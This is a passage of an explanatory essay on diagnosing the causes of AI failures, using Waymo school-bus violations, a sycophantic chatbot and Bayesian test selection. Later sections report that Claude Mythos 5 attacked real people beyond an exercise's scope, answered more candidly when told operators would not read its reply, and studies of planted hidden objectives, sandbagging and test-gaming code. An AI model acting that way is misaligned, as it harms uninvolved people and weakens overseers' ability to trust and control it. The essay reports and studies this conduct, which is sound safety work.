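In this case, the software sent a request for help and a person gave it the wrong answer. If the car drove on because of that answer, the violation would have happened even if the November fix had worked perfectly. From the bus's cameras, this looks like the fault in the recall report, because in both cases the car stops and then leaves too early.

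The worker's answer may not be the whole cause either. The NTSB hasn't published what the worker could see or determined why the car needed help. Waymo could show the same images to 50 other remote workers, mixed with images of buses whose signals are off. If most also answer "No" to the original images, the images or the wording of the question are probably at fault. If nearly all answer "Yes", Waymo should look at this worker's training, workload and time pressure. Waymo could also change the software so that a single answer can't send a car past a bus when the car's cameras detect a stop arm.

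The NTSB is also investigating a violation two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that the agency later added another from March 25. Neither report gives a cause for these two violations, so the cause may be the January mechanism, the one from the recall, or something else.

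### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. NHTSA said that most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

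The two statements are compatible. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period since the fix is much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number fell from 10 to 3. The published counts show the opposite pattern from NHTSA's, with 25 violations by mid-November and only about ten more by the end of March. So NHTSA's majority must include incidents that the two districts haven't made public, perhaps from Waymo's own records.

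Judging by Austin's numbers, the November fix made less difference than whatever happened later. The district recorded five more violations in the roughly five school weeks between the end of the rollout and mid-January. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, seven or eight would be expected, but chance alone would produce five or fewer about 24% of the time, so these weeks are weak evidence of improvement. The district recorded no violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query, which would be practically impossible at even one violation a week.

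If Waymo's statement is complete and the bus cameras worked as before, violations in Austin therefore fell sharply in the spring. The November release is unlikely to explain a drop that came four months later. Waymo may have improved the software again, changed its instructions to remote workers, or routed cars away from school buses. Rerouting would reduce violations without making a car more likely to stop when it meets a bus.

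### Failures per encounter

To tell these possibilities apart, investigators need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of such encounters a week, but he gave no failure rate. NHTSA (2025) had already asked for most of the necessary data in a letter to Waymo on December 3: how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version was running in each incident, and when the car had requested remote help. It also asked for video of the incidents and of any help from remote workers.

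With those records, investigators could calculate a separate rate for each mechanism. The numbers might look like this:

| What happened (invented rates per 100,000 encounters) | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Drove on to avoid blocking the bus | 120 | 0 |
| Never stopped | 40 | 40 |
| Drove on after a wrong remote answer | 10 | 20 |
| All violations | 170 | 60 |

In this example the fix removed the fault it targeted, and the overall rate fell by 65%. Cars still pass stopped buses, though, and one of the remaining problems has become more common. Engineers couldn't tell from the total alone whether the fix had removed that fault. If the first row had fallen only to 60, the mechanism would have persisted, and they would need to return to the priority rule.

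### The five causes compared with the record

Conflicting objectives are the best-supported explanation for the violations of autumn 2025. Waymo's report describes two goals, stopping for the bus and not blocking it, that a change elsewhere in the software brought into conflict. It doesn't specify whether engineers wrote the priority between them by hand or the system learned it, so the cause may not be conflicting rewards in training. The explanation is also Waymo's own, published without the underlying data. The January violation can be explained without such a conflict.

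The evidence rules out a general inability to stop for school buses. Cars of the same generation stop for many of them, and Waymo says the fault began with a software release, not a change in sensors. The cameras can still miss necessary information in individual scenes, as Waymo argues happened in Atlanta. On January 12, the bus's own cameras showed its signals clearly, but that doesn't establish what the remote worker was shown.

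Missing data could still explain the failures. Waymo's interest in different light patterns suggests that its engineers saw a gap in the data, and stopped buses in unusual positions are rare in driving data. But collecting more examples doesn't prove that a lack of them caused the failures. Waymo could find out by testing whether training on the new recordings reduces failures more than training on the same amount of ordinary driving footage.

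Some violations may have continued because the correction never reached the part that failed. The five violations in November may simply have happened because the cars hadn't yet received the update. In January the update was in place, but it changed how the software ranks two goals, which doesn't correct a remote worker's wrong answer. Further training on the car's own driving might not prevent a repeat either if the software still acts on such answers.

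Distribution shift is harder to judge. Waymo validated the fix before releasing it, so either its tests lacked the situations that later caused violations, or they included them but the failures were too rare to show up. Differences between cities are also hard to interpret. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents, although Waymo operates there too. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it may detect more violations. Running the same software on recorded encounters from both cities would show whether the difference comes from driving conditions or from detection.

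### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo declined the district's request to suspend service during school hours because it believed the November fix was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January, Peña said the company was confident its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers". That is a low standard, because human drivers often pass stopped school buses too. Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus on January 12, and a survey-based estimate that Blad cites puts illegal passes at 42 million a year nationwide.

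The Austin district accepts that Waymo's 24 violations are few beside the more than 7,000 it has issued to all drivers. It objects that Waymo repeats the offense, while about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester didn't receive a second. The 98% figure is weaker evidence that people learn from a violation than it seems, because if about 1% of drivers get one in a semester by chance, about 99% of those who have had one would avoid another even if it didn't affect their driving. The fall in illegal passes in Austin, from at least 10,000 a year before the cameras to a little over 7,000, is better evidence that people respond.

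Koopman instead compares violations per vehicle. He estimates that Waymo had 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 violations come to 12 per 100 cars, against roughly 1 per 100 for human drivers. But a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day. In late 2025 Waymo's national fleet of two to three thousand cars drove about two million miles a week, perhaps three to five times as much per car as a private vehicle. Even after adjusting for this, Waymo's rate per mile is more than twice the human rate. This rough estimate mostly describes the old software, because 19 of the 24 violations came before the rollout ended. Waymo could support its claim by publishing violations per encounter for the current version, alongside the human rate at the same bus stops.

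Koopman also argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver, not just an average one, in each specific situation. He argues that Waymo should avoid stopped school buses until its cars meet that standard.

### Flooded roads and construction zones

Waymo did restrict where its cars drive after two other failures in 2026. On April 20, an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Since the car had detected the water, more pictures of floods wouldn't have been the obvious remedy. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, while it developed a permanent fix. Such a restriction can prevent harm before anyone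 has found the cause, but a month without incidents under it isn't evidence that the cars have learned to stop for deep water.

The second recall involved freeway construction zones and listed two possible faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs in April without recognizing them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognize and respond to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. This time, Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

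Waymo stopped freeway driving again and released software that addressed both faults. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. If the failures stop, Waymo won't know from that alone which change was necessary, but it could find out by testing each one separately in simulation. The remedy also lets remote workers do more to help a car that has entered a construction zone, so their error rate will matter there too.

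## Combining the tests into a diagnosis

Nearly every test result fits several causes, so a team has to combine results before choosing an expensive remedy. The school bus violations probably had more than one cause, but they looked alike from the outside. A chatbot that keeps agreeing with users' mistakes poses the same problem.

### What each cause predicts

The table shows the results to expect from five tests if each cause acts alone. Feedback that never changes the faulty computation has two rows because it takes two forms, which produce different results. An asterisk marks a result that another cause would also produce in the same test. A dash means the test doesn't apply, because there are few corrected cases to examine.

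| Cause | Failing case moved to training conditions | Grader's scores on matched pairs | Expert-labeled examples, against random ones | Same examples, labeled by the usual graders | Influence of the user's mistake in cases that now pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing capacity | Still fails* | Correct answer higher* | No gain | No gain* | – |
| Missing data | Still fails* | Correct answer higher* | Gain* | Gain* | Small* |
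| Conflicting objective | Still fails* | Failure higher | Gain* | No gain* | – |
| Feedback without a usable signal | Still fails* | No difference | Gain* | No gain* | – |
| Feedback that changed only the output | Passes* | Correct answer higher* | Gain* | Gain* | Large |
| Distribution shift | Passes* | Correct answer higher* | Gain* | Gain* | Small* |

For the chatbot, moving a case to the training conditions means using a short test question to present a mistake it accepted forty messages into a conversation. The last column covers questions where the chatbot now corrects the user, and compares its raw scores when the user suggests a right answer with its raw scores when the user suggests a wrong one.

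No single test result identifies missing data or distribution shift, so diagnosing either requires a combination of results. Missing data is the likely cause if the failure also occurs under training conditions and training on examples labeled by the usual graders reduces it. Distribution shift is more likely if the chatbot passes under training conditions and the user's mistake has little influence on its answers there.

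It is safer to treat each entry as a likely result than a certain one, because some cases don't fit the pattern. The grader's scores will look right if the KL penalty conflicts with the correction. They will also look right if the model never produces a correct answer in training, even though training then gets no usable signal. Graders who miss mistakes may prefer a polished wrong answer, which looks like a conflicting objective.

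### Updating on three results

Bayes' rule turns such likelihoods into a diagnosis. If $P(c)$ is the probability of cause $c$ before a test and $P(e \mid c)$ is the probability of result $e$ under that cause, the probability afterward is

$$P(c \mid e) = \frac{P(c)\,P(e \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,P(e \mid c')}.$$

Suppose a team gives each of the five causes a probability of 20% and then gets three results. The chatbot answers the failing questions correctly when the prompt leaves out the user's opinion. It still agrees with the same mistakes in short test questions. And the grader scores agreement above correction on matched pairs. The likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

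| Cause | Correct without the user's opinion | Still agrees in short questions | Grader prefers agreement | Probability after all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing capacity | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7% |
| Missing data | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 8.3% |
| Conflicting objective | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 75.7% |
| Feedback never changes the computation | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 14.2% |
| Distribution shift | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2% |

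The first result nearly rules out missing capacity and leaves the other four causes at about 25% each. The second cuts the probability of distribution shift to 4%. A conflicting objective is then the most likely cause, but at only 35%, and the grader's scores are needed to raise that to 76%.

The diagnosis depends on the likelihoods, so the team should try other values for the ones it trusts least. If graders often miss the mistakes, the third likelihood for faulty feedback might be 0.5 instead of 0.2. The probability of a conflicting objective then falls to 62%, and the probability of faulty feedback rises to 29%. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the results are independent once the cause is known. If all three tests use the same 30 unusual questions, one odd feature of those questions could distort every result, and the team would be too confident in its diagnosis.

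So far, the calculation allows only one cause. Suppose the team adds a sixth possibility, that the objective conflicts and examples are also missing, with likelihoods of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. If all six possibilities start out equally likely, the combination ends at 46% and the conflicting objective alone at 41%. The probability that the objective is involved rises to 87%, but repairing it alone is less likely to be enough. If the combination starts out half as likely as each single cause, it ends at 30% and the conflicting objective alone at 53%.

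In either case, the team should repair the reward and then check whether the remaining failures cluster in subjects with few training examples. Such clustering would point to the combination.

### Which tests to run first

A useful test gives different results under different causes and costs little. Information theory offers a way to measure how well it separates them. Let $p_c$ be the probability of a certain result under cause $c$, and $\bar p$ the average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely the team considers each cause. The expected information from the test, in bits, is

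$$I = h(\bar p) - \sum_c P(c)\,h(p_c), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Identifying one of five equally likely causes takes 2.32 bits of information. At the start, the three tests in the example would provide an expected 0.30, 0.26 and 0.26 bits. If retraining without the suspected reward had a 90% chance of reducing the failure when the objective conflicts, 5% when capacity is missing and 10% under the other causes, it would provide an expected 0.38 bits. If retraining takes 20 days and each of the other tests takes one, the shorter tests provide more than ten times as much information per day. After all three, 1.13 bits of uncertainty remain, and retraining would remove an expected 0.41 bits, so it may then be worth the 20 days.

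For a language model, costs usually suggest this order:

1. Confirm that the failure persists and that the version in use contains the correction.
2. Test the ability with prompts, by leaving out the user's opinion, allowing more reasoning and sampling many attempts.
3. Move failing cases to the training conditions, and change one factor at a time.
4. Score matched pairs, read the rewards on failing prompts, and plant errors to see whether graders catch them.
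5. Fine-tune on about 20 demonstrations, with a control model.
6. Trace the failure inside the network.
7. Retrain with targeted examples or without a suspected reward.

The first four steps take hours or days, while the last two can take weeks. For a robot, physical attempts are slow and can break things, so a team may want to examine recorded attempts and labels before running hundreds of new attempts.

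A company that uses someone else's model usually has no access to the weights, the training data or the grader. It can do the first three steps, and the fifth if the provider sells fine-tuning. It should put more effort into varying the wording and conditions, and run the same cases on competing models. These tests can show that the model has the ability, or that a certain condition triggers the failure. They can't show whether the cause is a conflicting objective or feedback that lacks a usable signal, because that requires the grader's scores. The company can still send the developer prompts that reproduce the failure, with the failure rate for each condition.

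### Why a successful fix doesn't prove the cause

In the table, expert-labeled examples help with every cause except missing capacity, so their success is weak evidence for any one of the other causes. Suppose they work 90% of the time when data is missing and 80% of the time when the objective conflicts. If those two causes were equally likely before the test, a success shifts the odds to only 9 to 8 in favor of missing data, a probability of 53%.

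Later reinforcement learning can undo a correction if the reward still favors the failure. Suppose new demonstrations cut the chatbot's agreement with mistakes from 50% to 1%, but the reward for agreement is still 0.2 higher. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy after a round of reinforcement learning has 7.4 times the starting model's odds of agreement. If each round starts from the previous model, agreement reaches 7% after one round, 36% after two and 80% after three.

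A line in the system prompt can mask any of the five causes. For example, an instruction to check every figure step by step gives a model more computation before it answers, which helps with missing capacity. It also states a rule that the training examples may never have taught, and it can counteract a habit that the reward encouraged or that earlier feedback failed to remove. It can also make a long conversation look more like the short tests from training. A team that keeps such a line should also test each new version of the model without it, to find out whether the model itself has improved.

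A successful fix is stronger evidence for a diagnosis if the diagnosis also correctly predicts other results. If a reward term causes the failure, removing it should help most where that term applied, removing another term of similar size should help less, and restoring the original term should bring the failure back. OpenAI's goblin diagnosis gained this kind of support when mentions of goblins fell after the company retired the Nerdy personality.

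A remedy sometimes works even when nobody has found the cause. In its review of four cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic studied what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing. It appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but didn't become more frequent during training, which suggests that the training tasks didn't directly reward it. More alignment training still reduced it on a held-out test.

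#### When one fix exposes another cause

Causes can also hide each other. Suppose users make 100 arithmetic mistakes, and a chatbot can check only 40 of them. It agrees with the 60 it can't check. Because its training rewarded agreement, it also agrees with half of the 40 it can check.

| Mistakes the chatbot agrees with, out of 100 | Old reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Can check 40 | 80 | 60 |
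| Can check all | 50 | 0 |

A better calculator fully supplies the missing capacity, but agreement falls only from 80 to 50. The remaining 50 failures all come from the reward, which previously affected only 20 of the answers. A team that missed this might conclude that the calculator half works and spend months improving it. Repairing the reward alone would prevent 20 failures and the calculator alone would prevent 30, but together they prevent all 80. Testing each fix separately makes both look weaker than they are. A team with two plausible causes should test all four combinations if it has the resources, and sort the failures again after every fix.

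Something similar could happen with robotaxis if cars that now stay stopped for school buses send remote workers more requests for help and so receive more wrong answers.

### Replaying a failure with one fact changed

When a failure happens during a long task, investigators can replay the task from a chosen point with one fact changed. If the model behaves differently, that fact mattered. Investigators need to compare the edited replays with unedited ones, because the same model can act differently from one run to the next.

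The UK AI Security Institute used replays after an incident in its own testing in July 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions against real people who had no part in the exercise. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorized actions in nine of the 43 runs.

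The model had often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, so the attack may have been an honest mistake. If so, clearer information would have prevented it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in a replay, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate.

This weakens the explanation that the model attacked only because it lacked that fact. The model might not have believed the statement, but other evidence makes this less likely. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies. The replay still doesn't identify the cause. Training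 may have rewarded finishing the task more than staying within the task's limits, or restraint learned in ordinary conversations may not carry over to long technical tasks.

In its review of separate incidents, Anthropic replayed a Mythos 5 transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan, varying the strength of the evidence that its surroundings were real. With added cues, the model wrote that its surroundings might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went beyond the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the cues. A team that read only the model's reasoning would have thought the cues had worked.

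When one unambiguous line stated that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This makes it less likely that a lack of concern for real systems alone explains the failure, and suggests that the model kept going as long as the evidence left room for doubt. The result differs from UK AISI's, but the tasks and the added statements also differed.

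Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model's own turns between the reminder and the replayed action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model could therefore follow the rule, which is evidence against a missing capacity as the cause. But its own recent activity quickly weakened the rule's effect. Stating the rule only once, at the start of a task lasting hours, might do little.

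The same kind of edit had a different result with Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Its failure came partly from wrongly assuming it had permission, so better information would probably help it more than it helped Mythos 5.

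Replays have limits. The model continues a transcript that already contains its earlier misconduct, so it may misbehave partly to stay consistent with that behavior. Anthropic also had another model simulate the outside world's responses in longer replays, and used AI graders to classify the results. Anthropic is most confident in differences between conditions, because an overly strict grader would be too strict in all of them.

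The replays also can't show whether a later model is safer. In a full simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better or worse on a real system. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating unwanted behavior as important evidence even when the model says in its reasoning that the situation is a simulation.

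### How well diagnosis works when the answer is known

Investigators of a real failure rarely learn its true cause, so they can't easily tell how often their methods are right. Researchers therefore test these methods by planting a problem in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. UK AISI later ran a contest to compare ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Access to the models' inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

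Contests with people are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery and deference to users who are wrong, in a model with 70 billion weights. They made four versions of the model for each behavior, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, for 56 models in all. The investigator could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any described the planted behavior.

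| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Continuing many varied plain texts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Continuing many varied answers after fixed opening words | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the network, which is encouraging for teams without access to the weights. Their advantage comes from a second model that writes many different inputs. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same tools did no better than plain chat.

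No tool was best for everything. The summaries lowered the overall success rate, but the investigator found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with them, compared with 17 for chat alone. It found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60. It had followed leads from the summaries instead of exploring for itself.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest of the four kinds of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest kind, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than plain chat. Tools that read or change internal activations raised success on the easiest models and slightly lowered it on those with the stronger training against confessing. A team that has checked a tool on one kind of planted failure can't assume it works on another.

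Good evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy even though the test summaries described it directly. Another model wrote programs that passed only the known tests. An internal tool picked out features about programming contests, but the investigator still asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

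These success rates are weaker evidence about diagnosis than they seem. Allowing ten guesses made success easier, and the narrow training that planted the behaviors may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. The investigator also only had to name a behavior, whereas a team with a sycophantic chatbot already knows the behavior and needs to find its cause. The test of beliefs about graders and the artificial distribution shifts described earlier are closer to tests of diagnosis, because researchers had created the causes. In a more complete test, researchers would build five chatbots that each agree with 30% of users' mistakes, each because of a different cause, and give them to teams who don't know which is which. Random guessing would identify the right cause 20% of the time.

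#### Tools that put internal activity into words

Some newer tools describe a model's activations in ordinary language. To build one such tool, a natural language autoencoder, Anthropic trains one copy of Claude to explain an activation in text and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that text. If the reconstruction is close, the text must carry much of the information in the activation. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible.

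A text explanation of a model's activations can carry enough information to reconstruct them well and still contain false details. Anthropic warns that these explanations can be invented. In its incident review, it gave them more weight when a second tool, which matches activations to single words, pointed to the same concept. It put more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions because researchers have more experience with them, but those are imperfect too. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one follow-up question, and in 27% when assured that the operators wouldn't read the reply.

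*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted toward near-term safety work, including finding the root causes of unwanted behavior. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now underlie monitors the company runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

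The same caution applies to diagnosis. Suppose such a tool mentions the grader in 60% of failures caused by a conflicting objective and in 20% of other failures. If the probability of a conflicting objective was 20% beforehand, one mention raises it to 43%. That is enough to decide which reward to examine next, but not to justify rebuilding it. More mentions from the same tool would add less than they seem to, since they could all share one error. Scoring matched pairs or retraining without the suspected reward would give evidence that doesn't depend on the tool.
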